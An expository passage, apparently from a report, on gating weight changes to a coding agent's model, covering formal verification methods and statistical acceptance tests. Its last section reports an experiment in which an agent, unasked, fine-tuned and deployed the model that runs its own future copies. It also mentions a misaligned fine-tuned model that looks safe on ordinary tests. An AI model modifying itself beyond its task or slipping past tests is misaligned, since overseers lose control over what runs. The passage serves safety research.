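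The largest results for language models have important limits. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and tries to certify its next token for every input vector within a small distance of a given one. At a distance of 0.002, it succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. These certificates are not proofs, because they depend on an estimate of how fast the output changes near the sample, multiplied by a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 raised the success rate to 54%, but searches for counterexamples showed that some of those certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the searches provided useful evidence for the method by finding no errors in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

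*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model to make a proof possible. At the scale of GPT-2, it replaces one mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program. It then proves several properties of the result over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, including that it is equivalent to the program. These proofs cover only that mechanism in the modified model, not GPT-2 itself.

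No tool in the competition handled a network close to the size of the company's model. The main model in Fan and colleagues' weight-editing experiments had 27 billion weights, more than 350,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer. For a model of that size, the gate could not currently get a proof of even a precise requirement, such as "never writes a command that deletes a file in the test folder", so it would have to reject the fine-tune.

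### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A proof that uses no understanding of how a network works has to cover a huge number of cases. Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), asked whether understanding a network can shorten the proof. They trained small transformers, made of little more than one attention layer, to pick the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

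Suppose a network's input is a list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy, but each number added to the list multiplies the work by 64.

A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism. A network can solve this task by giving larger numbers higher attention scores and then copying whichever number gets the most attention. If the largest number's score is at least g above each of the other three, its share of the attention is at least

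1 / (1 + 3e⁻ᵍ)

For g = 5, the largest number gets 98% of the attention. Suppose that with full attention it would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of any other answer, and that the other numbers could at worst put it 20 points behind. The right answer then leads by at least 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4 points, so the network answers correctly. If attention scores always rise with the numbers, g depends only on the largest number and the runner-up. That leaves about 2,000 pairs to check instead of 16.8 million inputs, and the number of pairs stays the same for a longer list.

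The shorter proof usually gives a weaker result. If the two largest numbers have nearly equal scores, with g = 0.1, the formula guarantees only that the largest gets at least 27% of the attention. The network may still answer correctly, because the remaining attention may do no harm, but the proof must count the input as a possible error. A network that is right 99.9% of the time might therefore have a proven accuracy bound of only 90%. A proof that distinguishes more cases can raise the bound, but it takes longer to check.

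*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in general terms. A program V takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E of how the network works, and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations tended to give tighter bounds, so the bound can also be used to grade the explanation.

This suits a formal gate well. If someone has proved that V returns a valid bound for any weights and any explanation, the explanation can come from an untrusted proposer, because a wrong one only produces a weak bound. After a fine-tune, the gate can run V on the new weights with the old explanation. The bound stays high if the mechanism has survived, but will probably drop if it has changed, in which case the gate rejects the new weights unless the proposer finds a better explanation.

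The approach has not been extended to anything like a full language model. Gross and colleagues studied one-layer networks without the other main components of a transformer, on a toy task, and even there they couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. The main obstacle they identify is unexplained noise in the weights. Suppose an output includes 100 small unexplained terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 0.1 in size. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1 in size. In a deeper network, these worst-case errors compound from layer to layer until the bound is useless.

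Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could assume typical noise instead of the worst case. That might give informative estimates for larger models, but a gate that accepted those estimates would no longer rely on proof.

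## Proving only that a small weight change is safe

No current verifier can check a network the size of the company's model from scratch. But a fine-tune starts from a working network and usually changes each weight only a little. If the company has good reason to trust the old network, a proof might only have to cover the change. Several methods take this approach, and they are the best evidence against the claim that weight changes can't be checked by proof.

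### The difference between two networks

Suppose a network multiplies its input x, a number from 0 to 1, by 2 and then by 3. Fine-tuning changes these weights to 2.1 and 2.9. The old output is 6x and the new one is 6.09x, so they never differ by more than 0.09. A verifier that bounds each network separately finds that the old output lies between 0 and 6 and the new one between 0 and 6.09. Those bounds show only that the difference lies between −6 and 6.09.

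Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, follow the difference itself through both networks, layer by layer. Say that a weight w multiplies a value a in the old network, and that in the new network the weight is w + e and the value is a + d. The two products differ by

(w + e)(a + d) − wa = (w + e)d + ea

Here (w + e)d comes from differences in earlier layers, and ea comes from the change to this weight. In the example, the outputs of the first layer differ by 0 to 0.1. The second layer multiplies that by 2.9, which gives 0 to 0.29, and lowering its own weight from 3 to 2.9 adds between −0.2 and 0. So the final difference lies between −0.2 and 0.29, which is wider than the true range but much narrower than −6 to 6.09. ReLUs between the layers do not widen these bounds, because a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart.

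If the range is still too wide, ReluDiff picks the input that seems to affect the difference most, splits that input's range in half and tries again on each half. The company would have to specify only a region of inputs and a limit on how far the outputs may differ.

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff and two other tools on 49 networks with 300 to 4,096 hidden units, after cutting the networks' weights from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 requirements, while neither of the other tools proved more than 413. One of those tools ran for several hours without proving that a network gives the same output as an identical copy, which ReluDiff proves in under a second.

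The largest network, which recognises handwritten digits, was much harder. When every pixel could vary by up to 3 grey levels out of 255, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 requirements. Cutting weights to 16 bits is also a much smaller change than most fine-tuning. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) address pruned and retrained networks. They tie the equivalence requirement to the network's confidence, which lets a proof cover large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen inputs.

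A small difference in outputs is guaranteed to preserve a decision only if the old decision was clear. If the old network scores the digit 7 three points above every other digit, and no score moves by more than 1, then 7 still wins by at least 1 point. If 7 led by only 1 point, the proof doesn't show which digit wins.

### Reusing the old proof

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and proves the requirement in each one. After a small change to the weights, the same division into cases often still works. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool built on this idea.

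The paper's example is a network with four ReLU units and two inputs between 0 and 1, whose output must never fall below −14. The verifier's first bound allows outputs as low as −21, so it picks one unit and checks the cases where that unit is active and inactive separately. The full proof takes four such splits and nine bounds, five for the final cases and four that were too weak to prove anything. For the updated network, IVAN starts from the final cases and computes only those five bounds. It can also drop splits that helped little the first time, which leaves three bounds.

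IVAN reuses only the list of cases from the old proof and recalculates every bound with the new weights. As long as the cases cover every input, a badly chosen list wastes time but can't produce a false proof, so a gate could accept the list from an untrusted proposer.

On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft collision networks. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also reports speedups in most cases, provided the change isn't large. Ugare and colleagues point out that less of the old proof can be reused for networks than for programs, because a network update often changes weights in many layers, while a program update usually changes a small part of the code.

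These methods need a proof about the network before the change, and nobody has one for a large language model. If that proof would take a million years, one 2.4 times faster would still take more than 400,000 years.

### Computing an edit that meets a requirement

In provable repair, someone states what the network must output, and an algorithm calculates new weights that provably comply. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a fast way to do this for a single layer.

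Each weight in a ReLU network affects both the size of the output and which units are active, meaning which ReLUs receive a positive number. As a weight changes steadily, units switch on and off, and each switch changes how the output responds to the weight. This makes it NP-hard to find the right change for even one layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two jobs by making two copies of the network. The switching copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are active. The value copy calculates the output with those units active, and only its weights may change. Before any change, the pair produces exactly the same outputs as the original network. When one layer of the value copy changes, the output for any given input is a linear function of the change.

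In their example, a network with one input returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The requirement is an output between −1 and −0.8 for 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 for 1.5. If a, b and c are changes to three weights in the first layer of the value copy, the new outputs are

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

A standard solver for linear problems finds the smallest change that works, which is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.133 and c = 0. The outputs become −0.8 and −0.2. A checker can confirm these outputs by putting a, b and c into the two formulas.

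The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. Between the points where units switch on or off, the output is a straight line, and the repair doesn't move those points. So the output stays between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5 if it is within that range at 0.5, at 1.5 and at the one switching point between them. Changing a single weight by 0.2 achieves this.

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired three larger networks:

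| Network | Weights | What they specified | Measured effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (SqueezeNet) | 727,626 | the right label for each of 752 images | accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 points |
| Digit classifier | 88,010 | the right digit for every image on 100 lines, each running from a clear picture to a foggy one | accuracy on clear digits fell by 2.4 points |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | safe turn advice on ten flat slices of the input space | none of 5,466 correct answers became wrong |

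Each repaired network met its specification completely. Repairing the image classifier took eight and a half minutes. Ordinary fine-tuning also got all 752 images right, but it lowered accuracy on other images by 13 to 15 points.

The guarantee covers only the specification. The algorithm finds the smallest change to a layer's weights, but this may not be the smallest change in behaviour, so Sotoudeh and Thakur had to measure the side effects by testing. The safety rule for the aircraft network covers all five of its inputs, but they could find the switching points only on two-dimensional slices. Of 5,466 known violations outside the ten slices, 290 remained after the repair. For a language model, the equivalent of the 752 labelled images would be a list of exact inputs with the right next token for each.

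The repaired network also needs both copies, so it isn't just a new set of weights for the old program. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) cites later methods that keep the original architecture or also guarantee that the repair stays local.

Other researchers have proved what an edit does to a network's skills. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) disabled one attention head and three other units in a tiny transformer whose vectors have eight numbers. They proved that this removes one skill and preserves another for every possible six-token input, even with small disturbances to the input vectors. They also built an edit to a two-input network that passed tests at 40,401 points but left the unwanted skill intact in a narrow band between those points. Ordinary training produced three similar cases among 160 small networks.

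For a larger transformer with standard attention, Uddin and colleagues had to block attention at certain positions instead of disabling components. That proof covers disturbances of up to about 0.009, while replacing a single token moves the vectors by 2.94. They add that the method needs an exact definition of the skill, such as telling whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks. Real harmful capabilities, they note, may not have such a definition.

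Repairs without a proof can also work well. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model's edits removed all 16 detected flaws, and 14 of the repairs broke no correct decisions on about 420,000 test requests. But every edit that wrote weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic. A proof about a weight edit therefore has to cover the number format the installed network uses.

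### A safe distance around the old weights

A gate can also do most of the verification in advance by proving that a whole range of weights is safe. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with an interval. A proof for the intervals covers every network whose weights stay inside them. Wider intervals allow larger changes but give looser bounds on the network's outputs.

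The two-unit network from the discussion of verifiers is small enough to work this out by hand. It calculates

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(wx₁ − x₂)

with w = 1 and both inputs between 0 and 1, and its lowest output is 0. If the requirement is y ≥ 0, there is no room for error, and raising w to 1.1 violates it. If the requirement is y ≥ −0.2, the network has a margin of 0.2. Because x₁ is at most 1, a change in w changes y by no more than the same amount. Every w from 0.8 to 1.2 is therefore safe, and the gate needs no new proof for any of them.

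The same reasoning works for any number of weights. Let θ₀ be the list of old weights and θ the list of new ones. The size of the change, ‖θ − θ₀‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the old network is a distance m from violating the requirement, and its behaviour moves by at most L per unit of weight change. L is the Lipschitz constant. The new network's distance from a violation is then at least

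m − L‖θ − θ₀‖

This is positive whenever ‖θ − θ₀‖ is less than r = m/L. Every network inside the ball of radius r around the old one is therefore safe, and the gate only has to check that a change is smaller than r. The check is sound if m and L are correct.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, proposes this check as an alternative to gates that use a trained classifier. The main example is a network with 240 weights that steers a simulated robot past three round obstacles. "Safe" means that the robot's centre never enters an obstacle on any of 100 fixed routes. The closest it comes to one is 0.3260, and Scrivens uses 44.57 for L, so

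r = 0.3260 / 44.57 = 0.00731

If all 240 weights change by the same amount, each can move by about 0.0005. Scrivens tested 200 random networks inside the ball, and all were safe. Measuring a change takes about a hundredth of a millisecond, compared with 410 milliseconds to simulate the robot. But the ball is small. Scrivens tested the classifiers with random changes that had a typical size of about 0.15, and fewer than one in a million of them would fall inside it.

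The value 44.57 is also an estimate. Scrivens tried about 300 changes to the weights, took the largest effect per unit of change and multiplied it by 2.5. Some untested change could have a larger effect, so this ball isn't proven safe.

For similar controllers with up to 17,408 weights, Scrivens also calculated L analytically and presents the results as proved bounds:

| Weights | Margin | Analytical L | Radius from analytical L | Radius from estimated L |
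|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.481 | 53.6 | 0.0090 | 0.063 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 141 | 0.0021 | 0.026 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 1,849 | 0.00017 | 0.035 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 6,533 | 0.00003 | 0.024 |

The analytical radius shrinks almost 300-fold from the smallest controller to the largest. A change of 0.00003, spread evenly over 17,408 weights, moves each weight by about 0.0000002. For a weight near 1, that is about twice the smallest change that a 32-bit number can represent.

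The derivation is also very brief. It tracks how sensitive the robot's path is to each weight, starting from the old controller, which gives the slope at the old weights. A proof also needs a limit on how much the slope can grow elsewhere in the ball, and Scrivens doesn't spell out this step. A more general bound, which allows for the worst growth over time, gave 3,227 for a controller with 240 weights, compared with 112 for the path-specific method.

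The ball can be larger if only some weights are allowed to change. For one controller with 240 weights, Scrivens estimated that the radius is 37 times as large when only the settings that control the speed of its units can change.

### Moving the ball

A system that keeps improving soon reaches the edge of its ball. Scrivens then calculates a new margin and a new L for the current network, confirms that the network is safe, and draws another ball around it. If every margin and L is correct, all the networks in the chain are safe, by the same induction as for the compilers.

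For the robot with 240 weights, ten balls in a row improved performance by about 10%. In the run Scrivens lists in detail, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 because better routes passed closer to the obstacles, and the ball's radius fell from 0.050 to 0.007. A system that improves by using up its margin has less and less room for further changes.

In a simulated robot arm with 496 weights, the margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61. There, "safe" meant that the average reward stayed above a threshold, so any gain in reward was also a gain in safety. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001. Four of five runs had no false acceptances, but the fifth had 6 in 400 checks. A sound check would have had none, so the margin or the estimated L must have been wrong at least once in that run, despite the safety factor.

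### Ten prompts and a 7-billion-weight model

Scrivens also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights. The fine-tune changed only a LoRA adapter with about 1.26 million weights and ran for 200 steps. The safety test consisted of ten adversarial prompts, and the starting margin was 1.0. With an estimated L of 90.59, the radius was 1.0 / 90.59 = 0.0110.

Of the 200 steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball, so the gate accepted them without a new safety test. The other 42 left the ball and triggered a test, which the model passed every time. Each test started a new ball. By the end, the adapter had moved 2.583 from its starting point, or 234 times the radius. The loss fell from 9.64 to 1.75, so the fine-tune changed the model substantially.

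Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The gate accepted 151 steps without a test, almost as many as before. But the model failed 20 of its 49 tests, and its final score was 0.98, which Scrivens counts as unsafe. Either the gate accepted an unsafe model inside a ball, or the system continued with a model that had failed its test.

Scrivens describes the mechanism as independent of the safety test because the share of accepted steps hardly changed between tests. But a stricter test usually leaves a smaller margin, so a ball based on a real margin should shrink and the gate should accept fewer steps.

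The margin of 1.0 is also hard to justify. If a score of 0.98 on 50 prompts counts as unsafe, then a model that passes all ten prompts is one failure, or 0.1, away from unsafe. A margin of 0.1 would reduce the radius from 0.0110 to 0.0011.

### Whether a pass rate can have a Lipschitz constant

Even the smaller radius is valid only if the pass rate changes by at most L times the distance between two sets of weights. With ten prompts, the pass rate can only be a multiple of 0.1. Suppose it is 1 for one set of weights and 0.9 for another. It must jump somewhere on the straight line between them, so that line contains two sets of weights, as close together as we like, whose pass rates differ by at least 0.1. If they are 0.0001 apart, L must be at least 1,000. The required L grows without limit as the distance shrinks, so no finite L works unless the pass rate never changes.

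Proving a ball safe requires slightly less than this, because the proof only compares each network with the one at the centre. If the nearest jump is some distance away, a safe ball exists, but sampling is a poor way to find its radius. Small changes that don't cross a jump leave the pass rate unchanged, so the measured slope is zero until the model starts to fail.

The company could instead measure the gaps between token scores, which change gradually with the weights. Suppose the model always picks the token with the highest score. Let g be the smallest lead of any chosen token over its closest rival, across all ten answers. If no score moves by more than L per unit of weight change, then every answer stays the same within a distance of g/(2L). This would be a proof if someone could prove that L is a valid bound. But ten answers of 200 tokens contain 2,000 choices, and a single near-tie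 makes g tiny. The proof would also cover only those ten answers, which the company could check by running the ten prompts again.

If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance of a safe answer changes gradually, but small shifts build up over a long answer. If a weight change moves the chance that the next token falls in any given set by at most 0.001, the chance of a safe 500-token answer could still move by up to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39.

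Scrivens used a gradual measure in a companion experiment on GPT-2. A network counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3, which left a margin of about 16.3. Dividing that margin by an estimated L of 0.168 gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. All 50 networks tested within the cap were safe, and 8 of the 100 tested outside it were unsafe. Unless all 8 were at least 97 away from the centre, the estimate of L was too low. Perplexity is also a poor measure of harm, since a model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice.

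Scrivens acknowledges that L is only an estimate for large models and calls computing a proven value the key open problem. The companion paper derives a formula for transformers with LoRA adapters and concludes that about 2.3 training steps would fit inside the ball for a model the size of Qwen-7B. But the listed radii seem to leave out how much later layers can amplify a change in an earlier one, which is a factor in the derivation. If each of 27 later layers could double the change, the radius for the first layer would be about 134 million times smaller.

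### What a gate can accept on this basis

Provable repair is a counterexample to the common argument that a weight change can't pass a formal gate because nobody can state what the new weights must do. Someone wrote down the right labels for 752 images, and an algorithm produced new weights for a network with over 700,000 weights, along with a proof that they meet this requirement. ReluDiff needs even less, since nobody has to know what a good output is to require that "the outputs differ by at most 0.05".

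A gate that requires proof only of safety can still let a network improve, as long as the useful weight changes are small enough to stay inside the ball already proved safe, or the system has the resources to run a full proof each time it draws a new ball.

The company lacks two things it would need to prove that the coding agent's fine-tune is safe. The first is a proved limit on how much the fine-tune can change a model with billions of weights, which better mathematics might eventually provide. The second is a proved safety margin for the old model. The company would need to measure how far that model is from deleting a test, for example, on every input it might receive, and prove that this distance is always greater than zero. It has no such proof for the model it already runs, so proving that the change is small would not prove that the new model is safe.

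## Accepting a weight change by test when no proof is available

The company can't prove that its fine-tune is safe, but it still has to decide whether to install it. In practice, it would give the old and new models the same held-out problems, score the answers, and install the new model if the gain were large enough, much as Fan and colleagues did with their weight edits. This test requires a way to score answers but no specification of the network. It will sometimes be wrong, so the company has to decide how much error it can accept.

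### How many problems a test needs

Let dᵢ be the new model's score on problem i minus the old model's. If scores run from 0 to 1, dᵢ lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the new model is really no better on average. If the company draws n problems independently, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that luck alone produces an average gain of t or more:

P(average of dᵢ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−nt²/2)

An error budget is the total chance of a mistake that the company will accept over all its updates. With a budget of 5% for 1,000 updates, each update gets 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, because the chance of at least one mistake is never more than the sum of the separate chances. If the company installs a model whenever it scores at least one percentage point higher, t is 0.01, and each update needs

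n = 2 ln(1/0.00005) / 0.01² ≈ 198,000

paired problems. Other thresholds need fewer:

| Gain required on the test | Problems for one update at 5% | Problems per update when 1,000 updates share 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 59,915 | 198,070 |
| 5 points | 2,397 | 7,923 |
| 10 points | 600 | 1,981 |

The number of test problems needed depends more on the size of the required gain than on the allowed error. Halving the required gain multiplies the number by four, while making the allowed error 1,000 times smaller multiplies it by only 3.3. With only its 200 bug reports, the company would need a gain of 31.5 points. The old model fixes 120 of them, so the new one would have to fix 183.

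Even with 198,000 problems, a model that is exactly one point better will score below the threshold about half the time. According to a formula in Wu and colleagues, such a model will pass 95% of the time with about 476,000 problems, because the company can then lower the threshold to about 0.65 points.

Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic because it allows for the two models disagreeing on every problem, while a small fine-tune leaves most results unchanged. The company can instead count only the problems that exactly one model solves, and calculate how likely the new model would be to win at least as many of them if each were decided by a fair coin flip. If the models disagree on 10% of problems, a one-point gain passes this test with a little over 15,000 problems.

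### What a pass certifies

Passing the test shows, with a stated chance of error, that the new model scores higher on average than the old one on the kind of problem the company sampled. The new model may still do worse on some types of bug, and it may do something harmful that the score doesn't measure.

Rare failures are hard to exclude even when the test checks for them. Suppose the company checks for deleted tests and finds none in all 198,070 problems. At the same error level of 0.00005, this result rules out only failure rates above 1 in 20,000. An agent that handles a million tasks could still delete tests in 50 of them. A proof that the agent never deletes a file in the test folder would cover every permitted input.

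The guarantee also depends on how the company runs the test. It must finalize the new model, the number of problems and the threshold before it sees any results. It must also draw the problems independently from the tasks the model will face, which is hard because some of those tasks, such as next year's bug reports, don't exist yet. If the tasks change, the guarantee still holds only for the old ones.

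Reusing a test set also breaks the guarantee, though less obviously. Suppose 1,000 programs answer 200 yes-or-no questions at random. Slightly under half of them will get more than 100 right. If we keep only those programs and take their majority vote on each question, the vote will be right on about 90% of the 200 questions but no better than chance on new ones. This happens without any training on the answers, because knowing which programs scored above half is enough. A gate that accepts and rejects changes using the same problems each time leaks the same kind of information to whatever proposes the changes.

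The safest remedy is to use a fresh set of problems for every update, but 1,000 updates at 198,000 problems each would require 198 million problems. Wu and colleagues prove that a limited form of reuse is valid. The company can keep one fixed pool, freeze the new model, and then draw problems from the pool at random, with repeats allowed. The error bound holds even if earlier tests used the same problems. But it covers only accuracy on that pool, so the voting programs above would get a valid certificate for their 90% accuracy. With a pool of 200, the company could also measure that accuracy exactly by running all 200 problems.

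### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu and colleagues build these ideas into a full procedure for self-improvement called a Statistical Gödel Machine. Schmidhuber's machine must prove that switching to a rewrite is better than continuing to search. The statistical version replaces that proof with a certificate that the candidate has a higher average score than the current system on one declared measure. The certificate does not show whether a longer search would find something better.

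The system may change its model, training procedure or code, but not the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. It can screen candidates on development data without limit. It then freezes the one it picks, reserves part of the error budget, and only then draws the test problems. A candidate that fails the test still uses up the part reserved for it.

If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, an equal split is impossible. One alternative gives attempt k

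αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

where δ is the whole budget. These shares add up to δ however long the run goes on. With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the tenth gets 0.045%, and the thousandth gets 0.000005%. For a one-point threshold, Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 336,000 problems at the thousandth attempt, compared with 198,000 under the equal split.

The company may also want to stop a test early when the result is clear. With an ordinary 5% test, a company that checks after every problem and stops at the first pass will eventually accept a change that does nothing. Wu and colleagues describe a test that allows such checking and works like a bet. The company starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction, say 20%, on each problem. The money is multiplied by 1.2 if only the new model solves the problem, by 0.8 if only the old model does, and otherwise stays the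 same. When the new model is no better, the expected amount never grows, so the chance that the money ever reaches 40 units is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. On the first attempt, the company can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches 40 units.

This test can easily miss small gains. One win and one loss turn 1 unit into 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 units, so the new model must win clearly more often than it loses just to keep the money from shrinking.

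In the first experiment, Wu and colleagues had the system adjust a method for calculating integrals, in 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. When the system used only a quick screening test of eight problems, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that was no improvement. With the full procedure, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test for each change did equally well with fewer comparisons than the full procedure.

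In a simulation where the effect of each change was known, at most 0.2% of runs accepted a non-improving change under the shared budget, compared with up to 4% under the plain test. Almost all the errors that the budget prevented involved changes with no effect, which do little damage. In settings where the largest available gain was 0.10, the budget also cut useful changes accepted per run from about 1.3 to 0.3. With at most 512 comparisons, a change with that gain passed 4.6% of the time at the tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test could have raised this above 14.6%.

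The procedure has also been used to accept a real change of weights. An image classifier trained itself further from its current weights at several learning rates, and the best candidate was tested on 25,000 draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. Only the new model was right on 3,941 draws, and only the old one on 954, a gain of 11.9 points, so the system installed the new model. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on development data, but in the test it alone was right on 401 draws and the current model alone on 405, so the system kept its current weights. On 12,804 separate images, the accepted model scored 77.4%, up from 65.4% before the change. Each test took about half a minute.

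That is a single run with two attempts, starting from a model with plenty of room to improve. Wu and colleagues no longer count several gains from their earlier experiments as certified. On one standard image task, the average gain over 25 paired training runs was 2.35 points, but the lower bound on it was about −80. They also distinguish a certificate for one file of weights from a certificate for the training procedure. If the company reran its fine-tuning script with a different random seed, it would have to test the new weights too.

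### A gate that allows continuous checking

In July 2026, Sengupta extended this approach to a coding agent built around a frozen language model. Like the bet above, its certificates are "anytime-valid", meaning they hold however often the system checks the results. The share for attempt k is proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)), which shrinks a little more slowly than in Wu and colleagues' version.

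In every reported run, the agent's small "adapter" was a list of short written instructions, such as "localize and edit early", with a probability for each, rather than a set of trained weights. The system adjusts the probabilities and does not change the model. Sengupta has designed a stage that would train a real LoRA adapter on successful work but has not run it, so the gate has not yet been tried on a change to a language model's weights.

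Before a new set of probabilities takes effect, one of the controllers can test it on stored past tasks and estimate how much the agent would forget. If the estimate is too high, the controller shrinks the change and tries again. A separate gate handles edits to the code and settings around the model. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts a penalty for how far the edit has shifted the agent's results, because an agent that changes itself also changes the data on which it is later judged. The penalty depends on a constant that nobody can yet measure reliably. Sengupta presents each statistical tool as sound on its own but leaves open whether the guarantees hold when the tools are combined.

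In its only reported run, the gate accepted no edits. That run fixed 36 of 52 real software bugs, the highest count of any configuration. The full system, with this gate switched off because it was slow, fixed 34, and the control, with every algorithm switched off, fixed 29. Because the gate accepted no edits, Sengupta treats its run and the control as the same configuration and attributes the seven-bug difference to chance. A company that compared single runs on 52 problems could easily install a change that does nothing.

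### Whether such a gate can accept improvements for ever

Scrivens argues that gates of this kind face a limit that engineering cannot remove. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that the gate accepts it if the change is safe. For a system that improves indefinitely, the sum of δₙ should be finite, so that false acceptances stay limited, and the sum of TPRₙ should be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting good changes. Scrivens proves that a gate can't meet both conditions if δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ, for some constant c and some p greater than 1.

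The theorem assumes that the gate judges each change by a set of measurements, and that any results a safe change could produce are also possible for an unsafe one. It also assumes that the distribution of results for safe changes and the distribution for unsafe changes each stay fixed throughout the run, and that results strongly favouring "safe" are rare enough.

Suppose, as a special case, that no test result is more than 100 times as likely to come from a safe change as from an unsafe one. Then, whichever results the gate accepts, its chance of accepting a safe change is at most 100 times its chance of accepting an unsafe one. If the δₙ add up to 0.05, the TPRₙ add up to at most 5. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept at most five of them on average, no matter how many were proposed.

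In general the ratio has no upper limit, but very high values are rare. Hölder's inequality then gives

TPRₙ ≤ C δₙ^β

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If δₙ is c/nᵖ, the right-hand side shrinks like 1/n^(pβ), and its total is finite when pβ is greater than 1. The assumption about rare results guarantees that some β satisfies this.

The proof is short and looks correct. It does not cover error budgets that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln²n), which is the form that Sengupta uses. For those, Scrivens gives a ceiling for any finite run. If the measurements follow two bell curves, the best possible gate accepts a safe change with probability

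TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Δ is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. With 1,000 updates, a 5% budget and Δ = 1, the gate would accept about 2 of 1,000 safe changes.

But the company can increase Δ by testing more. Δ grows with the square root of the number of independent problems, so if 100 problems give Δ = 1, then 1,600 give Δ = 4 and 6,400 give Δ = 8. By the same formula, the gate would accept 544 of 1,000 safe changes at Δ = 4 and nearly all of them at Δ = 8. The limit still exists in theory for any fixed size of test, and Wu and colleagues prove a similar result. In their example with at most 512 comparisons, however, the factor of 100 becomes 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, so no system will ever reach the limit.

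More testing helps only if the difference shows up on the test problems. Dubiński and colleagues' version of GPT-4o was misaligned mainly when prompts resembled its training data, so it would look much like a safe model on ordinary questions, however many were asked. For changes like that, Δ stays small and Scrivens's limit is realistic.

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification, not classification, which goes further than the theorem does. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap. That overlap has to be in the measurements, because under a fixed definition of safety each file of weights is either safe or unsafe. The Lipschitz ball is also a rule for accepting or rejecting a change. It can avoid false acceptances only because it is applied to the exact weights, where the theorem's assumption fails.

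Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on changes to the robot controller with 240 weights, and all of them failed. A fixed classifier accepted unsafe changes at an average rate of 37%. Another, retrained during the run, rejected everything after step 42. A deep network classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly but still accepted dozens of unsafe changes. Most of these classifiers received the full list of weights, so the theorem can't explain why those failed. They probably learned too little from their examples.

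Those methods also predicted safety without running the new controller in full. When Scrivens gave three other methods access to the complete simulation, two of them had no false acceptances. The company's gate is closer to these two because it runs the new model, though only on a sample of the tasks the model will face.

### Tests in practice

A test protects the company only if every change has to pass it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which a coding agent replaced its own model without being asked. The agent and an application it maintained both used the same open-weight model. The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language, and at first got every held-out query wrong. The researchers told the agent to make the application handle these queries correctly, and said nothing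 about training.

The agent had access to the weights and training tools, and could deploy a model. It identified the shared model as the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which would also run future copies of the agent. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task suggested it, although they completed the whole update less reliably. They were more likely to propose it when they had training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code.

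Irregular also showed that updating a model could cause it to absorb sensitive information and repeat it later, or to lose a refusal it had learned. A test on the query language would have measured only the translations, so a model with either fault could have passed. Irregular recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model at all, and on how the resulting model is evaluated and approved.

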